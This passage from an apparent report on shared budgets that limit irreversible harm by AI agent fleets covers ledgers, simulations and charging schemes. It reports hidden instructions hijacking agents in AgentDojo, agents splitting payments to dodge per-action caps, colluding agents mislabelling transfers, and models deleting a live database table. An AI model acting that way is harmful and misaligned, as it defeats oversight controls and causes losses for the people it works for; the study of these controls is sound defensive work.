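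A ledger that meets these requirements guarantees that total charges stay within the budget. This guarantee assumes that no agent can spend under another's name, that all copies of a balance agree, and that the charges come from a trusted source, though the paper calls the bound unconditional. If an agent could pass its orders off as another company's, the ledger would add up the charges correctly but assign them to the wrong account.

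The guarantee does not apply to actual losses. If the program charges $5,000 for an order that ends up losing $20,000, the ledger will still show $5,000 and allow the next order. Actual losses stay within the budget only if the charges are high enough to cover them, including when one event causes losses on many orders at once.

The budget also refills on a schedule. A short period between refills limits sudden bursts, and a longer one limits slow campaigns. Neither limits the total permanent loss over many periods, just as an annual allowance for draining bog doesn't limit how much bog is eventually drained.

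Mohammadi and Bindschaedler cite Sahoo's budget and argue that simply adding up scores suits a few closely supervised agents but not a large fleet. Their own ledger also adds up charges, but the trusted program may raise the charge for the next action if it detects in time that many agents are responding to the same event.

### Fifty purchasing agents

To test the idea, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each order may be up to $50,000, and there is a limit on how often an agent can order. The company is willing to lose up to $250,000 in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps.

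On a quiet day, each agent has a 1-in-2,000 chance of proposing an order at each step, so the whole fleet proposes about 25 orders. The typical order is worth about $15,000, and the company can recover three-quarters of an order's value on average, so it stays well within its limit. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying immediately look sensible to every agent. For 50 steps, the chance of an order rises to 1 in 20, which adds about 125 orders.

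The researchers ran the simulation 300 times with only the checks on individual agents, and 300 times with a shared budget of $250,000 added. With individual checks alone, every order was within the rules, yet the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. The average loss was about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance, as expected from roughly 150 orders that each lose about $4,000.

With the shared budget, the company never exceeded its tolerance in 300 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of exceeding it of up to 1.3%, according to the paper's 95% interval. The average loss was about $120,000, less than half of what the company was willing to bear. This is because the program charged each order 52% of its value, a share that the actual loss exceeds only one time in twenty, while the average loss was 25%. When the charges had filled the budget, actual losses were therefore about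 25/52 of it. An order could still lose more than its charge, but over some thirty orders, high and low losses largely averaged out.

The price alert gave every agent a good reason to buy, so this failure can happen without malice or malfunction. Kurady and colleagues give a smaller example in which an office-supplies agent makes three $90 purchases. Each is under the $100 limit for a single purchase, but together they exceed the $250 daily limit.

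### Larger fleets

The researchers then varied the number of agents and left the company's tolerance at $250,000.

| Agents | Average loss with individual checks only | Multiple of the tolerance | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | Below 1 | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | 2.4 | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | 9.7 | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | 48 | About $120,000 |

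In the three larger fleets, each agent adds about $12,000 to the average loss. At that rate, a company would reach its loss tolerance with its 21st agent, so a trial with ten agents would look safe.

The figure of 48 is the paper's most dramatic result but also its least realistic, because a company that runs a thousand purchasing agents is probably larger than one that runs ten and can bear a bigger loss. If its tolerance grew in proportion to the number of agents, the multiple would not grow. The comparison applies better to a company that starts with ten agents, finds them useful and adds hundreds more in a few months, because its finances will not have grown as fast.

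### Split transfers

With individual checks, the split $1.5 million transfer described earlier raised the average loss from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, only $459,000 of the transfer went through, no matter how finely the attackers split it.

Attackers gain nothing here by splitting their orders, because the charge depends on value and not on the number of orders. Thirty orders of $50,000 are charged $26,000 each, and 300 orders of $5,000 are charged $2,600 each. Both come to $780,000, more than three times the budget, so the ledger stops them at the same total. The attackers still take most of what the budget allows, since the charges on $459,000 come to about $239,000, and honest agents have almost nothing left to spend that day.

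The paper counts this as within the tolerance, but that depends on how much stolen money the company can recover. The attack adds $375,000 to the loss, which is 1.5 times the tolerance and a quarter of $1.5 million, so the simulation seems to treat stolen money as no harder to recover than money spent on ordinary orders. If none of the stolen money came back, the $459,000 would by itself be nearly twice what the company was willing to lose. The ledger would prevent this only if it classified such a transfer as unrecoverable and charged its full value.

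### Stopping the fleet after a loss

A company could instead let its agents work freely and halt all of them when its losses reach the limit. Engineers call this a circuit breaker. It requires only a record of the company's losses so far, not an estimate of how much each order might lose.

In the simulation, a circuit breaker with instant data on every loss stopped the fleet when losses were 3% over the tolerance. It allowed about twice the losses that the ledger did, and so about twice as many purchases. A company that always knew its losses at once and could bear a small excess might reasonably prefer the circuit breaker.

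With a delay of 50 steps, the average loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than the 2.4 with no circuit breaker. The price alert also lasted 50 steps, so most of the orders had gone out before the first loss was reported. If the 1,000 steps represent an eight-hour day, the delay is 24 minutes. Few companies find out that quickly whether a supplier will take an order back, and someone who sends a damaging email may not learn of the harm for weeks.

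### How far to trust the simulation

Arithmetic alone shows that checking each order separately cannot limit the total. The simulation adds the size of the excess, which depends on the researchers' choices. If the price alert had made orders ten times as likely instead of a hundred times, it would have produced about 12 orders, and the company would have stayed within its tolerance.

The budget also succeeded partly because of how the simulation was set up. The researchers derived the 52% charge from the same distribution that the simulation used to generate losses, so the charge was bound to be correct. A real company would have to estimate it from past orders, which may not include a day like the one in the simulation. On the other hand, a working system would return room to the ledger when an agent cancelled an order or won a refund. The simulation never did this, which made the budget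 look worse.

The ledger software took a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge in all three ledgers. With 32 processes competing for one tenant's ledger, it could still complete several hundred thousand of these cycles a second. But the test ran in the memory of a single machine and saved nothing to disk, so it did not show whether the ledger could survive a crash, which is one of the four requirements set for the ledger software.

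Agents on different machines also have to check the shared balance over a network, which takes far longer than a few microseconds. If the connection fails, an agent must either wait or act without knowing what the others have spent. The paper recommends waiting, because if two agents can spend the same part of the budget, the system can only record overspending, not prevent it. For orders to a supplier, even a second's delay would rarely matter.

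To test whether agents act together outside the simulation, the researchers examined 38,452 records of agents working on two public benchmarks. In one, separate runs of the same task tended to produce the same external actions, such as a payment or a deletion, which is unsurprising because the agents had the same assignment. The other, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions hidden in a document or message can hijack an agent. On average, a hidden instruction led to the same external action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though those agents were working on different tasks. This is better evidence that one trigger can cause a whole fleet of agents to take the same action. It does not show how often a company's agents encounter such a trigger, and a newer model might resist more of the instructions.

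### Running totals in use

Several companies already check a running total before an agent spends money. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes a service, launched in August 2026, that lets agents pay for data, web content and other online services. Before signing a payment, the service compares the amount with what remains of the session's budget and refuses any payment that would exceed it. The check runs outside the agent because an agent may pay twice after a failed attempt or misread a reply as permission to spend.

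However, a session covers a single interaction with one agent. If a company starts fifty sessions with a cap of $100 each, its agents can spend $5,000 in total without exceeding any cap. The cap is also optional, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed standard for purchases by agents, has a similar rule. A user signs a mandate that authorises an agent to buy things later, when the user is absent. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires that the amount requested, plus everything already spent under that mandate, stay at or below a maximum. This is the ledger's inequality applied to a single mandate, so a user who signs five mandates of $1,000 has authorised $5,000 in total, even if they never added up the amounts.

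The protocol is hard to judge in practice. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*. Many of the 48 threats they list involve giving the agent false information before it signs anything. A budget would limit the loss from a purchase based on that information, but the purchase would still look valid.

Microsoft ran into the double-spending problem while building TokenOps, a system that limits what agents spend on AI models. Its engineers gave two agents a joint $2 budget for one job. Each agent kept its own count starting from zero, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. The engineers replaced the two counts with one shared ledger. In a trial with 27 scored runs, 26 finished within their spending cap, compared with 18 without any controls.

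By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after each call. This avoids a delay, but two agents can briefly work from an outdated total. Operators can choose a strict setting that checks the shared total on every call. The default is sensible for model fees of a few cents, since a small overrun costs little, but it would be a poor choice for deleting records.

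The software package Cycles is the closest match to the three-level ledger. According to its documentation, a reservation may have to fit the budgets of a tenant, a workspace, an application, a workflow and an agent at once. The documentation is not a test of how well this mechanism works.

A shared limit on the number of actions can add protection to a shared limit on money when the user knows how many actions there should be, which the company with the price alert did not. *ActWithin* (2026) considers a user who approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and lets an agent replace one of them with a revised version. The correct plan is to replace the payment of 12, so a limit on the total value of replacements must be at least 12. An attacker could then replace the three small payments instead and leave the payment of 12 unrevised. All four payments would be wrong, for a total of 24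 units. A limit of one replacement across the whole batch reduces the worst case to 16.

The payment budgets from AWS and AP2 also count every payment at face value. A $400 hotel booking that the traveller can cancel for free uses as much of the budget as a nonrefundable $400 payment.

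## Deciding what each action is charged

Charging a cancellable booking like a final payment uses up the budget on losses that will never happen. A company could instead count actions, or charge each one for its residual loss. Because that loss is uncertain, *The Irreversibility Budget* sets the charge at a high percentile of it. At the 95th percentile, the actual loss exceeds the charge one time in twenty. The table compares the three charges for some invented actions.

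| Action | Count | Face value | 95th percentile of residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel room with free cancellation | 1 | $400 | $0 |
| Order stock from a supplier who accepts some returns | 1 | $15,000 | $7,800 |
| Sign a two-year contract with no way out | 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Delete the only copy of some customer notes | 1 | $0 | $2,000 |

A count treats the hotel room and the contract as equal. Sahoo's scores improve on this by giving harmless actions a zero, but they stop at 1, so they can't distinguish a large permanent loss from an enormous one. Face value usually overstates the harm of a purchase, and it misses the deletion because deleting something has no price. Residual loss gives a sensible charge for all four actions, if someone can estimate it.

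Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested charges based on residual loss by giving simulated purchasing agents a mixture of refundable and final orders. With a separate charge for each type of order, the agents completed 1.8 times as much business by value as under a face-value cap, and 1.7 times as much as under the best cap that ignored type. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike. A company whose agents make only one kind of purchase would therefore gain little from setting charges by type.

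### When the charge is wrong

When the researchers halved the charge for an ordinary order from 52% of its value to 26%, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. At 26%, a $250,000 budget allows about $960,000 of orders, which lose about $240,000 at the average loss of 25%. That leaves almost no safety margin, so a slightly unlucky day is enough to exceed the limit.

Charges that are too high block business. At four times the correct charge, each order used up more than twice its own value, and agents completed only 5% of the business they proposed. A manager will notice that quickly, whereas a charge that is too low goes unnoticed until losses occur. This is a good reason to start high and lower the charge as evidence accumulates, although a company that loses 95% of its agents' work may switch the ledger off before the charge comes down.

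Lying about an action's type has the same effect as setting its charge too low. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million instead of $459,000, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The proposed defence is a registry that identifies each action from evidence the agent does not control, such as the tool called and the receipt returned. If the registry can't identify an action, the program applies the highest charge among the types it could be.

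### What it costs to undo an action

Estimating residual loss requires knowing how an action might be undone and at what cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calculates this for actions with several possible outcomes. In its example, an agent shops online, and every step costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10.

Putting an item in the basket costs at most 1 to undo. Undoing an order costs 3 if the item has not shipped, because the agent must cancel, search for the item again and put it back in the basket. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it first, for a minimum cost of 12. The worst-case cost has no upper limit, because the item may sell out while the agent is adding it to the basket, and each time this happens the agent must search again.

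A percentile is a reasonable compromise, because charging 12 ignores the failed attempts and an unlimited charge would ban the order. For example, if each attempt to add the item succeeds nine times in ten, two attempts are enough 99% of the time, and the 95th percentile for a shipped order is 14. However, this calculation requires the success rate, and the planning models that Canonaco and colleagues use contain no probabilities.

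In such models, the worst-case cost of undoing an action often has no limit. Of 1,871 actions in a standard set of planning problems, the researchers found 383 that an agent can always undo within a known cost. They found 506 others that an agent can eventually undo, but with no limit on the cost. Another 158 were irreversible, and the tests could not classify most of the rest.

### Chen's toll

Hao-Hsuan Chen, who works on risk and insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, treats each action as something to insure. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* sets the charge, or toll, by comparing the action with a cautious substitute:

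toll(a) = ρ(loss if the agent does a) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

The safe default is the least committing action that serves the same purpose, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The function ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single amount and gives extra weight to large losses. Chen mainly uses

ρ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γL)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes and a higher γ means more caution. Suppose an email has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss. The average loss is $10, but with γ at 0.005 per dollar, ρ is $181. If saving a draft would cost a certain $2 in delay, the toll is $179. When the safe default is riskier than the action, the toll is zero, so an agent can't earn extra budget by being careful.

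The contract fixes the safe default in advance so that the company running the agent cannot erase the toll by choosing a reckless alternative for comparison, such as emailing the entire mailing list. Even with a fixed default, the toll leaves out any harm that the default would also cause, so the budget does not count the harm from urgent warnings that sit unread as drafts.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, assigns a safe default to each of seven classes of action.

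| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | View an order | The action itself |
| Adds data | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment, up to a fixed cap | Issue a coupon | The action itself |
| Changes data | Update an address | Record the change without making it |
| Destroys data | Permanently delete an account | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
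| Binds an outside party | Email a customer | Pass the request to a person |

For an action in any of the first three classes, the safe default is the action itself, so its toll is zero. An action that fits several classes goes in the outside-party class if that is one of them, because a sender can't unilaterally cancel someone else's obligation.

The program has to classify an action by what it does. In one of Chen's tests, an agent sent a command to delete a database table through a general-purpose tool. With a budget of 500 units, a program that checked only which tool was used charged 230 and allowed the command, while one that read the command charged 1,000 and blocked it.

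A malformed request raises a similar problem, because it does nothing and so looks safe. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, reports that one model, Kimi-K2.5, produced invalid output about 36% of the time. If malformed requests were free, a company might save on tolls by choosing an unreliable model. Chen proposes reserving enough to cover the costliest plausible reading of the request and adding a fee.

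### The budget guarantee

Nobody knows exactly how much harm an action will do, so the program charges a deliberately high estimate. As with the shared ledger, the charges for all allowed actions add up to at most the starting budget. If every estimate is at least as high as the true harm, the total harm also stays within the budget. If the estimates are all high enough at once with probability 1 − δ, the total harm stays within the budget with at least that probability.

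Requiring all the estimates to hold at once is demanding. Chen applies the same reasoning to actual losses and divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the actions. With a 5% chance of failure over 1,000 actions, each estimate may be too low only one time in 20,000. Few companies have records of 20,000 comparable deletions from which to estimate such a rare loss. Charging each action its 95th-percentile loss is a much weaker safeguard, since over thirty independent orders there is a 79% chance that at least one loss exceeds its charge. This matters little when the thirty losses are similar and average out, but a great deal when a single loss could be larger than the whole budget.

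The estimates must also stay valid while the agent reacts to them. Common statistical methods set a safety margin from past cases and assume that new cases will resemble them. An agent that learns which actions have low charges may gradually favor those whose risk the program has underestimated.

A guarantee also protects only against harm that exceeds the budget. Chen let three AI models propose changes to a real database. One task encouraged them to delete a table that was still in use. The deletion would cause a loss of $1,350 under the test's rules, and the program charged about 6,360 units for it. With a budget of 500, the program prevented the loss in every run, as guaranteed. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did so in two of five, even though the ledger was working correctly.

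### Why splitting does not lower the total

The free class for small payments applies its threshold to each action separately, and Chen's tests showed how to exploit this. A single $500 refund had a charge of 675 units, which exceeded the budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons each fell below the cap, so the same $500 went out without using any of the budget.

The remedy is to base the charge on a running total. Let *E* be the amount refunded so far and let Φ(*E*) be the charge for that whole amount. Mathematicians call Φ a potential function. The charge for the next refund, of size *e*, is the increase it causes:

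charge = Φ(E + e) − Φ(E)

Suppose a series of *n* refunds takes the total from *E*₀ to *E*ₙ. The charges add up to

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁)] = Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(E₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, as they did for distances from a baseline, and only the first and last remain. The sum therefore depends on how much the agent refunded, not on how it divided the refunds, a result called the no-splitting theorem. In Chen's example, the first $50 is free and each further dollar adds 1.5 units to the charge, so Φ(*E*) = 1.5 × (*E* − 50) once *E* exceeds 50.

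| How the agent refunds $500 | Charges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One refund | 675 | 675 |
| $200, then $300 | 225 + 450 | 675 |
| Ten coupons of $50 | 0 for the first, 75 for each of the other nine | 675 |

The same total charge can lead to different results. With a budget of 500, the program blocks the single refund, but it would allow the first seven coupons, worth $350, before the next one exceeded the budget. Chen therefore has the program calculate the charge for the whole set before any coupon goes out. To do this, the program must recognise the set in advance, which is the problem the legal tests against splitting are meant to address.

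The theorem also assumes that risk depends on the total and not on the order of events. This is reasonable for refunds but not for every task. For example, the museum's agent can safely delete its records after copying them, but if it deletes them first, they are lost.

### Why the theorem fails across separate accounts

The cancellation in the proof works only if each charge starts where the last one ended, but a new account starts from zero. In Chen's example, the first $100 of refunds through each account is free, and each further dollar is charged at 50 cents. A company would pay $450 to refund $1,000 through one account, but nothing if it opened ten accounts and refunded $100 through each.

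Chen solves this by adding up the refunds from all accounts under common control and charging 50% of the total, or $500. Of this, $450 comes from pooling the accounts and $50 from dropping the free allowance. The insurer must be able to tell who controls each account, even if the company uses new sessions, related firms or other agents. Refunds must also be added up across time periods, since a company whose allowance resets every month could otherwise spread its refunds over ten months and again pay nothing.

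Opening more accounts saves money only when the charge includes a free allowance or its rate rises with the total. At a flat 50% from the first dollar, the charge on $1,000 is $500 whether it goes through one account or ten. A flat rate is therefore harder to evade, but it can't raise the charge on each further loss as the total approaches a dangerous level.

### What privacy budgets show about adding charges

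Charges can also be combined in ways other than adding them. The most developed theory of these alternatives comes from differential privacy, a method of answering questions about a set of personal records without revealing much about any one person. Differential privacy fits irreversible harm well because nobody can take back a disclosure.

The method adds random noise to each answer. A number ε limits how much an answer can depend on one person's record. Let *x* and *x*′ be two sets of records that differ in one person's data, and let *A* be the program that answers. For every set of possible answers *G*,

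P(A(x) ∈ G) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ G) + δ

where δ allows a small chance of failure. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, one person's data can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε at 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

Under the simple rule, the values of ε add up, so 100 questions at 0.1 each cost 10. The "advanced composition" rule gives a lower total in return for a small extra chance of failure, δ′. For *n* questions with the same ε, the version in Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, is

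total = ε√(2n ln(1/δ′)) + nε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

The table uses ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

| Questions | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

The original 2010 version of the rule is slightly looser and gives about 5.9 for 100 questions. The saving comes from the noise, which makes some answers point towards the truth about a person and others away from it. These partly cancel, so the main term grows with the square root of the number of questions. The simple rule gives a lower total when there are only a few questions, and an accountant can use whichever total is lower.

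A similar saving is possible for money, but it is smaller because orders lose money on average, and those average losses do not cancel. The separate charges for thirty supplier orders of $15,000 each add up to $234,000. If the losses are independent and follow the simulation's distribution, the 95th percentile of their combined loss is about $132,000. A ledger that charged the lower figure could allow many more orders.

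Privacy engineers generate the noise themselves and can prove how it behaves, but a company does not control whether its suppliers all refuse returns on the same day.

### When later actions depend on earlier results

An agent usually sees the result of one action before choosing the next. Both privacy rules allow for this if the limit on privacy loss for each question is set in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) proves that if an analyst also chooses each limit after seeing the earlier answers, simple addition still works but the advanced formula no longer holds as stated. The analyst can respond to chance results, which disturbs the cancellation that the formula relies on.

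Whitehouse and colleagues recovered almost all of the saving with a privacy filter, a program that stops the questions before the total can exceed a budget fixed at the start. For questions at 0.1 each, a budget of 5.3 again allows about 100 of them.

A program can account for privacy loss more exactly by recording the full range of losses each question might cause, instead of a single number. This normally lets more questions fit the same budget, but it is less robust. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the budget can be exceeded when the analyst decides along the way how much privacy loss each question may cause. One question may be worse in typical cases and another in rare cases, so neither is riskier overall. An analyst who has seen the earlier answers can pick whichever does more damage at that point. Each possible series of questions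 fits the budget, yet the analyst's strategy as a whole may exceed it. The excess is limited, and it never arises if every combination of the permitted questions can be ranked from safer to riskier.

For an agent that chooses its own actions, this favours the crude rule of adding up worst-case charges. The rule wastes some budget, but its guarantee holds whatever the agent learns.

Even when charges are simply added up, the total depends on what is counted. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a budget for an agent that writes four candidate prompts from private data, with up to eight attempts at each. At 0.025 per attempt, the 32 attempts add up to 0.8, and failed attempts and retries count in full. *From One Query to Many* (2026) adds that a value of ε means little unless its publisher also states what it protects, which activity it covers and what counts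 as a release. A figure for an agent's irreversible harm would need similar details, since "$5,000 spent" could cover one session or a whole company's year.

### Losses that rise together

Adding charges works badly when one event makes many actions more harmful than expected. In a further test of the purchasing agents, the price alert also made orders harder to reverse, cutting the average recovery from 75% of an order's value to 25%. The average loss was now 75%, but the program still charged 52%. If such orders used up the whole budget, the company would lose 1.44 times that budget on average. Its losses exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the charges recorded in the ledger stayed within the limit.

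Raising the charge during the alert solved the problem only if the program detected the alert almost immediately. With a delay of five steps in a 50-step alert, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs. A delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the alert. The budget allowed only about thirty orders at the normal charge, and the alert produced two or three per step, so most of the budget was used within ten steps.

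In the public agent records described earlier, a planted instruction produced the same external action in 84% of runs on average, and even the least effective of the 35 instructions did so in 48%. The paper's conclusion that correlated actions are the common case goes too far, because the benchmark's designers planted the instructions to test whether agents would obey. The records also show only that agents acted alike, not whether the resulting losses became harder to recover at the same time, which is what caused the 59%.

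### Why percentiles can hide a risk

A percentile of possible losses, known in finance as value-at-risk, can miss rare, large losses. Suppose a deletion has a 4% chance of destroying $10,000 of data and otherwise does no harm. The loss is zero 96% of the time, so its 95th percentile is zero and the deletion is charged nothing. An agent could make a hundred such deletions without using any of its budget, even though their expected loss is $40,000.

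If each action is charged the 95th percentile of its loss, separate charges can add up to less than the combined risk. Suppose two independent deletions each have a 4% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. Each is charged nothing, because 4% is below the 5% cutoff. But the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile for the pair is $10,000.

A measure called expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases.

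| Measure | Charge for one deletion | Two separate charges | Risk of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Average of the worst 5% | $8,000 | $16,000 | $10,320 |

With expected shortfall, the separate charges never add up to less than the combined risk, however closely the losses are linked. But the estimate will still be too low if a company's records contain no day on which recovery fell to 25%. The measure also depends entirely on the rarest losses, which are the hardest to estimate.

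Chen's measure accounts for the rare loss but can still understate losses that occur together. Take two copies of the email, each with a 1% chance of a $1,000 loss. Priced separately, they total $362. If both would fail on the same occasion, the real risk is a 1% chance of losing $2,000, which the formula prices at $1,080. The program will charge enough only if it includes the first email's risk when it prices the second.

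### Money, data and reputation

All of these charges work only if a company can express its losses in one unit. A customer list sent to the wrong address may cost no money that week, so someone has to set a price per record to count it against a dollar budget. At $50 a record, a company with an unspent $250,000 budget could disclose 5,000 customers' details and stay within the limit, which few managers who approved that budget would have meant to allow.

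*The Irreversibility Budget* suggests that such cases may need a separate budget for each kind of harm. An action would then have to stay within separate limits on money, disclosed records and perhaps hours of lost service, and unused room in one budget could not offset harm in another. The simulation did not test this. Chen's system moves slightly in this direction. It doesn't charge for reading data but counts reads in a separate privacy budget. Chen leaves the question of what to charge for privacy to later work.

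Damage to reputation is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. A company could limit something it can count, such as the number of customers who receive a mistaken message, but one offensive message to a journalist may do more damage than a thousand wrong invoices. Separate limits can also miss combined harm. If an agent uses 90% of each of its limits for money, records and lost service in one afternoon, it stays within all of them, but the company may be worse off than if the agent had slightly exceeded just one.

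## Dividing the budget and acting when it runs out

A company that has decided what to limit and what to charge still has to decide how much of the budget each agent may use and what happens when it runs out. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, for example, fifty simulated purchasing agents share a budget of $250,000 a day, and a typical $15,000 order uses $7,800 of it.

### Ways to divide a budget

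Equal shares would give each agent $5,000 a day. No agent could use up another's share, and the shares could never add up to more than the total. But $5,000 would cover an order of at most about $9,600, so the program would block more than half of the orders. Much of the budget would go unused, since the fleet places only about 25 orders on a quiet day. Equal shares would also give departments a reason to run more agents, because each new agent would bring another share.

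The opposite rule is first come, first served, in which all the agents draw on a shared budget until it runs out. No budget goes unused while an agent needs it, but early requests go through however little they are worth, and every agent has a reason to hurry. Near Ashdown Forest, the first housing plan used 950 of the 1,000 vehicles a day in the budget, leaving 50 for its neighbours.

A company can soften this rule by capping how much of the shared budget any one agent can use. With a cap of 5% of the budget, colluding agents in the simulation could move $200,000 instead of $459,000. Fifty such caps add up to two and a half times the budget, so agents can still use what others leave unspent. But twenty colluding agents could use up the whole budget. The cap of $12,500 also blocks any order above about $24,000, although the company permits orders of up to $50,000.

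Nested sub-budgets set a limit for each workflow, which its agents share. In a test, a rogue workflow used as much of the company's budget as it could. With a single shared ledger, an innocent workflow completed only 48% of its work. When a sub-budget limited the rogue workflow to 60% of the company's total, the innocent one completed 89%, and the company's own limit still held. The sub-budget helped because it always left at least 40% for the other workflows. If every workflow has a 60% limit, however, two rogue ones can together leave a third with nothing.

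### Two papers a month

Limits on individuals control the total only if someone also limits the number of individuals or caps the total directly. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, recently ran into this problem. Volunteer moderators check submissions before arXiv announces them, and once announced, a paper is part of the permanent scholarly record. AI tools have made papers much quicker to write. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support requests.

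From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

About 21,100 people submitting two papers each could produce that total without breaking the rule, and there is no limit on how many people can submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expected large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit their papers, since each paper counts only against the person who uploads it.

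One month is too short a time to judge the cap. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of almost 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth. It also suits the problem described by Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, in a statement quoted by The Insider (2026). He said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which is sensible because a moderator has already spent time on them. But if arXiv needs to keep submissions within what its moderators can handle, it will have to set a monthly total and make any papers beyond it wait.

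### Groups that share a limit voluntarily

People sometimes keep to a shared limit without anyone enforcing it. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) tested when this works, using 400 students in groups of ten. The students could buy chips, which stood for giving up something to prevent shared damage, such as by cutting emissions. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips in total, everyone lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

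When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Knowing the exact size of the loss, rather than only that it would be between €10 and €20, made no significant difference. When the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, the loss was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. In the groups that knew the size of the loss but not the required number, students proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77.

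Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tried narrower ranges.

| Chips the group needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | None of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | None of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | None of 10 |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. Suppose the required number lies somewhere in a range *w* chips wide. One more chip then lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the student who buys it. An expensive chip costs that student €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying it therefore pays only if

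15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8

A range of 145 to 155 meets this condition, but 140 to 160 does not. With the wider range, each student does better by leaving the last chips to someone else, even though all ten would be better off if everyone bought them.

Better information can help even if it arrives late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played a ten-round game in which each group had to contribute a required total. Some groups knew the total was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Ninety per cent of the groups that knew the total reached $120, compared with 30% of the others. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 raised the share to 70%, while a vaguer warning raised it only to 40%. With ten groups in each condition,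 the rise from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant, although contributions after the more precise warning were significantly higher.

These players knew the odds, which many real groups do not. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found the worst results when players did not know even the odds, but *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other studies found no significant difference.

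The sums were small and the setting was a laboratory, but the results are a reason to doubt that departments will hold back if a company only asks them to avoid serious damage to its reputation. Announcing an exact ceiling may not be enough either, because the students also proposed exact targets, and most fell short of their pledges when the real danger level was uncertain. A ledger that blocks actions that would exceed the ceiling does not depend on each department's willingness to hold back.

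### AI agents sharing a resource

AI agents have often done no better than the students. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of agents share a resource, such as a fishery, that recovers only if they limit what they take. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term consequences. Agents in a 2025 study did better when the researchers had them explicitly consider those consequences. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which agents defeat their own purposes by taking too much energy.

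The GovSim models are old by now, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) still found groups failing to ration themselves. Five agents share a fishery, write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. Rules that pass apply automatically and can punish large catches or expel a member. In the harshest version, fishing alone cannot support all five. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted those rules down.

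The result is a good reason not to let the agents that use a budget vote on how to divide it, although refusing to expel a colleague is not obviously a mistake, and the researchers could steer how willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves or each other. Agents also have less incentive to hold back with an irreversibility budget than in a fishery. Catching fewer fish now leaves more for later, but an agent that leaves part of an irreversibility budget unused gains nothing unless it needs that room itself.

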